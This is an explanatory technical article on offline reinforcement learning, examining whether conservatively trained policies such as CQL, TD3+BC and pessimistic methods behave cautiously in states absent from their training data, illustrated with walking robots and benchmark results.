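# Whether conservatively trained offline policies act cautiously in unfamiliar states

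## Learning from recorded data, and what acting cautiously would mean

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, with no trial and error during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result, adjusts, and acts again, often millions of times. That is slow and expensive on a real machine and unacceptable on a patient. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as a standard example. The program learns from treatment histories, in which the actions are physicians' choices, and does not experiment on patients during training.

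The main methods in this field are called "conservative" because of how they estimate the value of actions during training. Policies trained this way don't necessarily act cautiously in situations unlike anything in their data. Most of the confusion arises because people use "unfamiliar" in two senses and "cautious" in several.

### A walking robot and its log

A walking robot's sensors, for example, report its joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt many times a second. Each reading is a state, and the action is the set of torques the motors apply next. The robot receives a reward after each action, a number calculated with a formula the designers choose. The reward might be the distance covered, minus a penalty for energy use and a large penalty for falling over. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions for each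 state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

Some older controller has already walked this robot for a few hours and left a log, in which each row holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Whatever chose those actions is the behaviour policy. It might equally have been a person with a joystick or a partly trained earlier program. The states in the log, and the actions that the log contains for each of them, make up the support of the data. The aim is to find, from the log alone, the policy with the highest expected total reward once it runs on the robot:

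$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

The simplest approach is to copy the log, which researchers call behaviour cloning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that copying is enough if the log already shows the best possible walking. Usually it does not, so the policy has to do something the older controller did not do. The same work states that a policy that improves on the older controller, known as the behaviour policy, necessarily visits a different distribution of states. A robot that walks a bit faster may only spend more time in postures that are rare in the log, but it can also end up in postures the log does not contain.

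### Why ordinary Q-learning overrates unrecorded actions

Most offline methods work through Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the classic way of estimating it, goes through the log row by row and moves each estimate towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

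The training target for each value estimate is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state $s'$. Computing this target is called a Bellman backup, and it makes every estimate depend on other estimates.

The problem comes from the "max", which is taken over all actions, including ones that the log never shows in $s'$. Suppose that in some forward-leaning posture the log contains two torque settings, with true values of 10 and 8. The log has no data on a third, much stronger setting, so the neural network that stores the Q-values extrapolates, and suppose it returns 30. The "max" picks the 30. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the previous step becomes 30.7, where the recorded actions would have justified 10.9. On the next pass that inflated number enters the target of the step before, and so on back through the log. Underestimates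 do far less damage because the "max" passes over them, so the procedure favors overestimates.

In online learning this error corrects itself, because the robot tries the strong torque, falls, and lowers its estimate. Offline, the robot never gets to try it. Levine and colleagues write that if a policy can produce unrecorded actions with erroneously high values, it will learn to do so. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still starts from this diagnosis, explaining that the values of rarely recorded actions rest on extrapolation and that the error spreads through the backups.

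The effect shows up clearly in experiments, including one that Levine and colleagues reproduce on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that the field uses as a standard test. A standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a Q-function side by side, learned only from recorded data. Its policy's return first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. However, Levine and colleagues also report that unmodified actor-critic methods can do very well when the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, which gives every action some chance of appearing in the data. The problem is therefore missing actions rather than offline data as such.

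Researchers have three usual remedies. Policy constraints keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy; TD3+BC, for instance, adds to the usual objective a penalty for moving away from the recorded action. Value penalties lower the Q-values of unrecorded actions so that the "max" no longer selects them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the best-known example. In-sample learning, such as implicit Q-learning (IQL), estimates values only from actions in the log, then imitates the better ones more strongly. These categories overlap. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) sorts the field into just two groups, value regularisation and policy constraint, and derives a link between the CQL penalty and explicit constraints on the policy. "Conservative training" is a fair name for all of these methods, since each either lowers the value of unrecorded actions or holds the policy near the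 recorded ones.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

All of this concerns out-of-distribution actions, which are actions that the behaviour policy did not take in states that the data contains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly applies the term only at recorded states, because training uses only the states in the log. What the Q-function or the policy would return in any other state never enters a target or affects an update, so it cannot cause the inflation described above.

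An unfamiliar state is a different thing: a state that the robot meets in use and that lies outside the recorded data. Mao and colleagues define the problem formally. It exists when there is some state $s$ with

$$d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}_T}(s) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = 0$$

The first term is the probability density with which the policy $\pi$ visits $s$ in $\mathcal{M}_T$, the environment where it runs, and the second is the density of $s$ in the dataset. The policy can reach $s$ even though the dataset has no data there.

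This definition is clear, but it is hard to apply as a test because a robot's joint angles vary continuously, and hardly any reading will exactly match a logged one. Anyone applying it must decide how close a state has to be to a recorded one to count as familiar, and that decision matters a good deal. A posture half a degree from a recorded one is technically "not in the log" but probably calls for no special care.

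The two problems also arise at different times. Levine and colleagues note that, for the basic algorithms, a shift in states affects performance at test time but not training, whereas a shift in actions corrupts training. The field worked on actions first because researchers could see unrecorded actions disrupt learning, while the harm from unfamiliar states appears after the policy is deployed. A method can therefore solve the action problem completely without reducing the state problem. For the robot, conservative training can produce sound Q-values at every logged posture without constraining the torques in a posture missing from the log.

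Mao and colleagues give three ways the robot can end up in such a posture. First, the policy may take an unrecorded action that leads somewhere new, because training did not keep it perfectly within the support. Second, the robot may get there by chance, even though every action so far was a recorded action in a recorded state. It may start from a position that no logged run started from, or a foot may slip in a way that it never slipped during recording. Third, something outside, such as wind or a passing person, may push the robot.

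Conservative training bears directly on the first origin only, because better estimates do not prevent outside disturbances such as wind. Outside disturbance can also be slower, as when the world changes after the recording ends. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) treat this change as a source of uncertainty separate from gaps in the data. The dynamics, rewards or task may shift, so that even an action that was best in the log no longer is.

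Conservative training also doesn't entirely prevent a policy from reaching unfamiliar states through its own actions. Mao and colleagues trained CQL and TD3+BC on a HalfCheetah dataset, ran the finished policies, and plotted the states from 50,000 samples of each against 50,000 from the dataset. Both policies tended to produce states outside the recorded region. The researchers then coloured the plot with values from a separate agent trained online to convergence, and the outlying states had extremely low values. These results call for some caution because t-SNE, the method used for the plots, distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, and because the researchers used the comparison to introduce their own method. Still, the task was a standard benchmark, and the policies left the recorded region without any outside disturbance.

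Once outside the recorded states, a policy may have difficulty getting back. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation, where the learner is given the correct action for every recorded state, an advantage that offline reinforcement learning lacks. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on recorded states and a run lasts $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could also collect correct answers in the states that its own policy reaches, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the second bound allows about one mistake per run, while the first allows a mistake at every step. The first bound grows with the square of $H$ because a single error can carry the policy into a state where the 1 per cent figure no longer applies, and it may keep making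 mistakes for the rest of the run. These are worst cases, and Levine and colleagues call the example somewhat beside their main subject, but the mechanism is the same whether the policy learned by copying or from rewards.

Papers often describe a policy's behaviour in such states in strong terms. Mao and colleagues call it "uncontrolled"; Ni and colleagues say more guardedly that policies may become brittle there, because conservative objectives rarely train them on such states explicitly. Both statements follow from how training works, but they don't establish how bad the behaviour is. A neural network's output for an unfamiliar input is usually related to its outputs for similar inputs, and near the edge of the data the result may be perfectly good walking. An "untrained" action is one that the training objective gives no assurance is sensible. It may still be sensible, and how often it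 is remains an empirical question.

### What "cautious" could mean

The word has at least four meanings here, and they ask different things of the robot.

The first sense is staying within the support, which means choosing actions that the data contains and so remaining among states that it contains. This is the sense closest to conservative training. Ni and colleagues define the support of a state as the set of actions whose probability in the data exceeds a small threshold, and for a state that the data lacks, this set is empty. Staying within the support can therefore keep the robot away from unfamiliar postures, but it gives no guidance once the robot is in one. Recorded actions are also not necessarily safe, since a log from a reckless controller supports reckless actions. An unrecorded action may be harmless or even the best one available, and Ni and colleagues stress that its absence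 reflects ignorance and is no evidence that the action is bad.

In a second sense, a cautious policy in an unfamiliar state chooses actions that lead back to recorded states, which researchers call state correction. If shoved sideways, the robot steps to recover a posture from the log. Unlike staying within the support, this specifies what to do in unfamiliar states, but standard training includes nothing that teaches it. Mao and colleagues object to methods that treat all recorded states as equally good places to return to, since a log can hold many poor ones. Their algorithm, SCAS, aims for recorded states of high value.

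Caution could also mean limiting the worst-case harm. A policy that is cautious in this sense picks an action whose worst plausible outcome is tolerable, whether or not the action leads back to the recorded data. The shoved robot might bend its knees and lower itself to the ground, giving up all forward progress to avoid a fall from full height. Some offline methods do something partly similar. They train several Q-functions and value each action by the lowest estimate. But in training they apply this pessimism at recorded states, and to total reward rather than harm. Reward reflects harm only as well as the designers' formula does, so if the formula penalizes falls only lightly, pessimism about reward will not make the policy careful about falling.

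The last meaning is recognising an unfamiliar state and then stopping or handing over control. The robot detects that its posture is unlike those in the log and stops relying on the learned policy. It then either passes control to a person or another controller (deferral) or takes a preset action (a fallback). Unlike the other three meanings, this one requires a way to tell unfamiliar states from familiar ones while the robot is running, and something better to switch to.

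A standard policy is a function that takes any state and outputs an action, or a distribution over actions that sums to 1. It has no "don't know" output. If a robot's policy receives a physically impossible set of joint angles, it still returns torques in the usual format, with nothing to mark them as a guess. The system can stop only if its designers made stopping one of the policy's actions or added a way to stop outside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook whose running example is a wireless network that drones help to serve, takes the second approach. Its offline policy proposes actions, which must pass through a separate safety gate before they reach the network.

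The four meanings can conflict, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. Steering back to familiar states may require a violent correction that risks more harm than a controlled descent. Stopping a robot's motors mid-stride makes it fall. A policy can stay close to its data for hours and then be unable to recover from one push. Most experiments in this field measure total reward, sometimes after a disturbance. A good score could reflect success on any one of the four, or luck at the edge of the data, so each result has to be checked against all four.

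## What conservative training guarantees, and for which states

The theorems about conservative training limit how much it can overestimate a policy's value at states in the dataset. They don't limit the Q-values or actions in unfamiliar states, because the training objectives average their penalties and constraints over recorded states.

### The conservative Q-learning objective

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function in rounds. In each round they look for the function $Q$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

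$$\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{penalty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{bonus}}\Big)+\frac12\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi}\hat Q^{k}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{Bellman error}}$$

The Bellman error is the squared difference between an estimate and its training target, which comes from the previous round's Q-function, $\hat Q^k$. With this term alone, the method would be ordinary Q-learning and would overestimate values.

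The penalty is the average Q-value of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, so minimising the sum pushes those Q-values down. Kumar and colleagues set $\mu$ to the current policy, or to the policy that would do best under the current Q-values. Either way, the penalty applies to the actions with the highest estimated Q-values, including any that extrapolation has overrated.

The bonus has a minus sign, so minimising the sum pushes up the Q-values of recorded actions. Here $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the empirical behaviour policy, the share of the log's rows for state $s$ that contain action $a$. In states where the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as they appear in the log, the penalty and the bonus cancel. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much both terms count relative to the Bellman error. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the conservatism, while a large $\alpha$ keeps the policy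 close to the log.

If a table stores the Q-values exactly, setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the result of one round:

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose that in one forward-leaning posture, the walking robot's log has a moderate torque in 90 per cent of the rows and a strong torque in 10 per cent. The current policy picks each half the time, and $\alpha$ is 1. The strong torque is five times as common in the policy as in the log, so its Q-value ends up 4 below its target. The moderate torque is less common in the policy, so its Q-value ends up 0.44 above its target. The policy's average value in this posture falls by 1.78.

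All three terms draw their states from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Kumar and colleagues chose this deliberately for the penalty, reasoning that it only has to cover unseen actions because ordinary training never reaches unobserved states. They add that the policy may still encounter a different distribution of states at test time.

### Two lower bounds

Kumar and colleagues prove two main results about how the learned values compare with the true ones. The stricter result is for a version without the bonus. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every state in the dataset and every action,

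$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)\le Q^\pi(s,a)-\alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\hat\pi_\beta}\right](s,a)+\text{sampling error}$$

The matrix $P^\pi$ describes how the policy moves from one state and action to the next, and $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ gives the discounted sum of a quantity over all later steps. The learned value is therefore at most the true value, minus the accumulated penalty, plus an allowance for sampling error. For each state and action, that allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows in the log. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the allowance, every Q-value at a recorded state is at or below its true value. This bound is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each action separately.

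Standard CQL includes the bonus and loses the pointwise bound. In the illustration the moderate torque came out above its target, and nothing stops such a value from exceeding the true one. The bound that remains concerns $\hat V^\pi(s)$, the average of the Q-values over the actions that the policy would take. When $\mu$ equals the policy, Kumar and colleagues show that for every state in the dataset

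$$\hat V^\pi(s)\le V^\pi(s)-\alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi_\beta}-1\Big]\right](s)+\text{sampling error}$$

The expectation inside the bracket is the 1.78 in the illustration. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the policy matches the log exactly. Kumar and colleagues prefer this bound because it is tighter and because policy training mostly uses the average. But under this bound, a single Q-value from standard CQL can be too high even at a recorded state. The description of CQL as a method that underestimates every Q-value fits the version without the bonus.

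Both bounds require the weight $\alpha$ to be large enough, except in the ideal case without sampling error, where any positive value works. They also require the actions that $\mu$ draws to lie within the recorded ones. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues even assume that every action appears in the log at every recorded state, so that no action there is out of distribution. The main proofs also assume that the Q-values are stored exactly, as in a table. An appendix extends the bound on the average to linear functions and neural networks. For neural networks, it uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory that treats very wide networks as nearly linear during training.

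In practice CQL updates the policy and the Q-function together, and the bound then also requires the policy to change slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the policy at a learning rate of 0.00003, at most a third of the Q-function's rate. They state this version of the theorem "for all states", but its condition compares the policy with $\hat\pi_\beta$, which they define only at states in the dataset.

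Another theorem is more relevant to deployment because it compares returns in the real environment. With high probability, the policy that CQL finds has a return at least as high as the behaviour policy's, minus a margin $\zeta$ that grows where recorded states have few rows. Since real runs can pass through unfamiliar states, the theorem limits how much those states can lower the return on average.

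The guarantee is still a weak form of caution. It holds only if the robot runs in the environment that produced the log, so it doesn't cover a shove from a passer-by. It compares the learned policy's average return with that of the behaviour policy, however reckless that was, and an average can hide a rare and very bad fall. The margin may also be too large for the guarantee to be useful, since part of it scales with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

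### Where behaviour constraints measure distance

Policy constraints work on the policy itself and leave the Q-values alone. Levine and colleagues write the general form as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions over actions. They argue that a limit on actions is enough to keep errors out of training, where only the actions can be new. That argument gives no reason to expect small errors in a state that the robot first meets in use.

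TD3+BC has the simplest constraint. TD3 is an actor-critic method that trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their estimates. According to *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a single change to its policy update was enough to match the best offline methods of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

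The $\lambda$ term rewards actions with high Q-values, and the squared distance pulls the policy's action towards the recorded one. Both terms are averaged over the dataset. A posture that isn't in the dataset has no recorded torque $a$ to subtract, so the robot's torques there depend on how the network generalises from the postures it trained on.

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) starts from an objection to constraints that make a policy match the recorded proportions of actions. Levine and colleagues illustrate the objection with a row of cells in which an agent must walk from a start to a goal, while the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step away from the goal. A policy that has to match the recorded proportions rarely reaches the goal, but one that only has to choose among recorded actions can step towards it every time, because the log contains that step.

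*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) therefore limits the maximum mean discrepancy between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, which its method, BEAR, can compute from samples of the two policies' actions alone. With a small or moderate number of samples, this distance depends mainly on whether the learned policy's actions fall among the recorded ones, and much less on their proportions. The comparison still requires samples of the behaviour policy's actions in a state, and the log has none for an unfamiliar state.

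Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) keeps filtering actions after training, but in unfamiliar states its filter also relies on extrapolation. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced BCQ to address extrapolation error, the error that unseen state-action pairs bring into the value target. BCQ fits a generative model to the log, and the model proposes actions resembling the recorded ones for a given state. In every state the robot reaches, the policy picks the proposal with the highest Q-value. When the state is unfamiliar, the model proposes actions that resemble those from other postures, and the Q-function ranks them without data.

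BCQ's constraint also doesn't guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that when a single behaviour policy generated the data, the batch methods of the time failed to outperform it.

Whichever distance is used, closeness to the empirical behaviour policy is undefined for states outside the log. That policy is the number of rows with a given state and action divided by the number of rows with that state, which is zero divided by zero if the state never appears. A model of what the older controller would have done could supply the missing probabilities, but it would have to extrapolate too. CQL, BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC don't penalise unfamiliar states directly, though some other methods do.

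### A worked example with one state variable

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, CQL overestimates the gap in Q-values between recorded actions and the actions it penalises. At recorded states, this steers the policy towards the recorded actions, as intended. Its effect at other states depends on how the Q-function extrapolates.

An invented example shows the problem. The state is a single number $s$, and all recorded states lie between 0 and 1. Action A appears throughout the log, while action B is rare and training penalises it. Suppose the fitted Q-values are straight lines:

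$$Q(s,A)=5+2s\qquad\qquad Q(s,B)=3+s$$

The gap between them is $2+s$. Suppose also that the policy is a softmax, as in Kumar and colleagues' analysis, so it picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. It then picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2+s)})$. At $s=0.5$, in the middle of the data, the gap is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92.

At $s=3$, far outside the data, the gap is 5 and the policy picks A with probability 0.99, a stronger preference than it has at the recorded states. The estimated value of A is 11, while the maximum at any recorded state is 7.

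But A's true value at $s=3$ may be a disastrous −100. Training would have produced the same lines, because no term of the objective contains that state. The lower bounds could also hold, provided that for $s$ between 0 and 1, A's true value is at least $5+2s$ and B's is at least $3+s$. All the theorems' guarantees would then hold, and the policy would still pick the disastrous action 99 times in 100 at $s=3$.

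Slightly different lines give the opposite result. If the fitted value of A were $6-s$, the policy would still prefer A at every recorded state. But at $s=3$ it would pick B, the action that training penalised, with probability 0.95. So the preference for recorded actions may not carry over to unfamiliar states either.

The linear example shows only that a Q-function can fully satisfy the conservative guarantees and still favour any action at all outside the data. It doesn't predict what a real robot would do, because neural networks need not extrapolate linearly. With another network, the gap might level off or shrink, and the action might turn out well.

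### How errors compound over a run

A single bad action in an unfamiliar state might do little harm if the policy then returned to a familiar one. The $H^2\epsilon$ bound on imitation from Levine and colleagues' tutorial instead describes a policy that leaves the states covered by the data and keeps making mistakes for the rest of its $H$ steps.

For example, suppose a policy errs 1 per cent of the time at recorded states, and after its first error it never returns to the data and every later action is wrong. In a run of 100 steps it makes about 37 mistakes on average, compared with one at a steady 1 per cent error rate. In a run of 200 steps it makes about 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the mistakes. The growth is slower than quadratic here because the policy can leave the data only once.

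The bound covers only policies trained by supervised learning on recorded states labelled with the optimal action. CQL and TD3+BC have no such labels and choose actions partly by estimated value, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Levine and colleagues offer it only as a warning.

Mistakes can also have smaller consequences than in this worst case. A robot with a stable gait, for example, may recover its usual rhythm one step after a stumble. The bound also counts every departure from the optimal action as a mistake, even if it does no harm.

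Offline reinforcement learning itself has results of a similar form. CQL's margin $\zeta$ contains the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which acts as an effective horizon, the number of future steps that still matter much. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a quadratic dependence on the horizon. The margin is an upper limit on the loss, so trained policies may lose less.

Levine and colleagues give a comparable bound for policy constraints. If the policy stays within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\epsilon$ from the behaviour policy, the distribution of states it visits stays within a divergence on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ from the recorded distribution. This gives a reason to expect behaviour constraints to keep a robot among familiar postures. But with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 100, which allows the two distributions to differ in almost any way. Levine and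 colleagues call the bound very loose in practice, and add that a smaller $\epsilon$ may greatly reduce performance, because every policy close to a poor behaviour policy may be poor too.

### Bounded generalisation near the data

Treating states and actions as either recorded or not, as we have so far, is too crude. Very similar states and actions should have nearly the same Q-values, and their true consequences are usually similar too. In *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose group also developed SCAS, derive bounds based on this intuition. They argue that methods which use only recorded actions are too conservative.

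Their starting point is a single training step on a recorded state and action $(s,a)$. Because a network's weights are shared, the step also changes the Q-value of a nearby unrecorded action $\tilde a$ in the same state. Apart from a small remainder, the change is

$$C_1\Big(\text{target}(s,\tilde a)-Q(s,\tilde a)+C_2\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert\Big),\qquad 0\le C_1\le 1$$

If $\tilde a$ is close to $a$, the $C_2$ term is small, so the Q-value of $\tilde a$ moves towards its own correct target, almost as if the log had contained $\tilde a$.

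The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The Q-function, its gradient, the rewards and the transition probabilities must all be Lipschitz in the action, meaning that each changes no faster than some fixed rate as the action changes. The Q-values and gradients must be bounded, the learning rate small, and $\tilde a$ sufficiently close to $a$. The limit on $C_2$ also includes the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot because joint angles vary continuously, so the limit as written gives no usable figure.

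The method built on this result, DMG, lets training look slightly beyond the recorded actions, up to a distance $\epsilon_a$. It computes each training target from two maxima, giving weight $\lambda$ to the best action in the wider set and weight $1-\lambda$ to the best recorded action. Mao and colleagues then consider the worst case, in which the Q-function may generalise badly even to nearby actions. If it changes by at most $K_Q$ per unit of action, the learned values at recorded states and actions exceed those of a method restricted to recorded actions by at most

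$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon_a K_Q\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With the illustrative values $\lambda=0.25$, $\epsilon_a=0.1$, $K_Q=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the excess is at most about 25. With $\lambda=1$, it could reach 99. If transitions are smooth and $\epsilon_a$ is sufficiently small, a further theorem bounds how far the policy's return can fall short of the optimum. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to $\epsilon_a$ and the shortfall of the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

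In tests on simulated robots, DMG reached a total normalised score of 1,183 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 1,033 for IQL and 1,010 for CQL. On six maze tasks it scored 439, against 392 for IQL. When Mao and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the learned Q-values grew and, in several runs, diverged. The experiments support the claim that a little extrapolation over actions helps but a lot is dangerous. They are ordinary benchmark runs, without pushes or changed conditions, and the scores measure reward.

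Mao and colleagues leave out unfamiliar states, arguing that training targets never contain them, and remark that the analysis for such states would be similar. The one-variable example shows what such a bound could guarantee. Suppose the fitted values at $s=1$, which are 7 for A and 4 for B, are exactly right, and that no true value changes by more than 10 per unit of $s$. At $s=1.1$, A is worth at least 6 and B at most 5, so A is still the better choice. The bound guarantees this until $s=1.15$. By $s=3$, A could be worth as little as −13 and B as much as 24, so the bound no longer helps.

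A guarantee for states near the data is thus possible in principle, and how far it extends depends on how quickly the true values can change from one state to another. Walking is a hard case because contact with the ground is abrupt. A state where the foot lands just on a kerb is nearly identical to one where it just misses, yet one of them ends in a fall. Relying on such a bound requires knowing a maximum rate of change that also holds outside the logged data, which can't be determined from the log alone.

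## Arguments that pessimism keeps an agent inside its data

The best argument that conservative training produces caution is about whole runs rather than single actions. What a policy would do in an unfamiliar state matters much less if its own choices never take it there.

Conservative training rests on what theorists call pessimism, the assumption that value is low where data is thin. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts pessimism, which encourages an agent to stay within its data, with the optimism of online learning, which encourages it to explore beyond that data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value might be high.

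### A preference for staying inside the data

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theorem. The "survival instinct" is an agent's tendency to choose actions that keep it within the support of the data for the rest of the run.

Copying the log does not produce this tendency. Suppose some of the walking robot's logged runs end because an engineer caught it just before it fell. A policy that copies the log will sometimes repeat the robot's last actions before a catch, but nobody will be there to catch it. A pessimistic method assigns a low value to whatever follows the end of these runs. The Bellman backup carries that low value to earlier steps, so the policy can turn away well before the point where the engineer stepped in.

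Li, Misra and colleagues first show the effect in a small grid, where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs that touched the lava stopped early, while runs that reached the key could stay there forever. They then replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or their negatives, and trained a pessimistic method, PEVI, whose penalty for an action shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times that action was recorded in that state. The policy reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while a policy that copied the recorded actions failed. The rewards held no useful information, so the PEVI policy must have learned from which runs ended early.

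The general claim is that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint down:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the logged reward, which may be wrong, and $c_\mu$ is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The proof relies on the log having no rewards from outside the data's support, so a large penalty for leaving the support is consistent with it. A pessimistic method has to perform nearly as well as possible under many reward functions consistent with the log, including one with that penalty, and it can do so only by staying within the support.

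The theorem requires that the data cover everything the best policy would visit from the usual starting states, and that the method be pessimistic enough. For good performance under wrong rewards, the data also needs a "positive bias", meaning that policies that stay inside the support also do well on the true reward. For safety, every recorded state must be safe, and some safe policy must be able to stay within those states. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that nine existing methods have the required kind of pessimism, but the nine do not include CQL, IQL or TD3+BC.

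The safety guarantee is equivalent to an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$, where $T$ is the first step at which the policy is outside the recorded states. More data and more pessimism lower this bound, but late departures hardly count because of the discount. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that left the data at step 460 of every run would still have $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$ just under 0.01. The guarantee also assumes that runs begin from the usual starting states and that the environment works as it did during recording.

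### Wrong rewards on simulated robots

The main experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated tasks. In two of the tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, a run ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Li, Misra and colleagues removed the recorded falls before training with wrong rewards. If a dataset includes falls, a policy can fall and still stay inside its data.

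The table shows the average number of steps before a run ended for CQL and for ATAC, an actor-critic method among the nine. The "medium" data came from a partly trained policy and the "expert" data came from a fully trained one. The last column shows results from training with the true reward but without the recorded falls.

| Dataset (average run in the log) | Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | True reward, falls removed |
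|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (457) | ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| | CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 | 504 |
| Walker2d, medium (840) | ATAC | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 | 990 |
| | CQL | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 | 130 |
| Hopper, expert (973) | ATAC | 999 | 997 | 995 | 999 | 1,000 |
| | CQL | 907 | 19 | 20 | 603 | 18 |
| Walker2d, expert (999) | ATAC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 994 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
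| | CQL | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998 |

An ATAC policy trained on the medium Hopper data to maximise the negative of the true reward stayed up for more than twice as long as the policy that produced the log. Its normalised score was 92, against 85 with the true reward. This is strong evidence that pessimism can keep a policy inside its data, and that a policy can learn a good deal from the data alone. It also makes ordinary benchmark scores harder to interpret, since a method can score well on such data without using the reward.

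CQL, the best-known conservative method, was much less consistent and did not reliably show the survival instinct. When trained on expert data with the true reward but no recorded falls, its Hopper policy lasted 18 steps. This suggests that CQL's usual success at staying upright depends heavily on recorded falls, which provide direct evidence that falling ends the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without marked endings. They also tuned every method for score rather than time upright, which may have contributed.

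An agent that stays inside its data learns the task only if the data is suitably biased. All recorded HalfCheetah runs have the same length, so survival time doesn't separate good runs from bad ones, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recorded behavior. On a more varied Hopper dataset, ATAC still stayed upright for over 900 steps under each wrong reward, but its score fell from 102 to between 48 and 77.

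A smaller experiment tested the safety claim on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues removed every transition with a cost, then trained ATAC and a similar method on the rest. ATAC kept within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, about as well as specialised safe methods that used the full data. But the filtered data contained no costs, so a policy that incurred any cost had done something the data lacked. ATAC's average cost was about half the limit on its best task and more than five times the limit on two driving tasks, so the policies regularly left the filtered data. The researchers call these results preliminary, and filtering may have left some tasks with no safe policy that stays within the filtered data, in which case the theorem would not apply.

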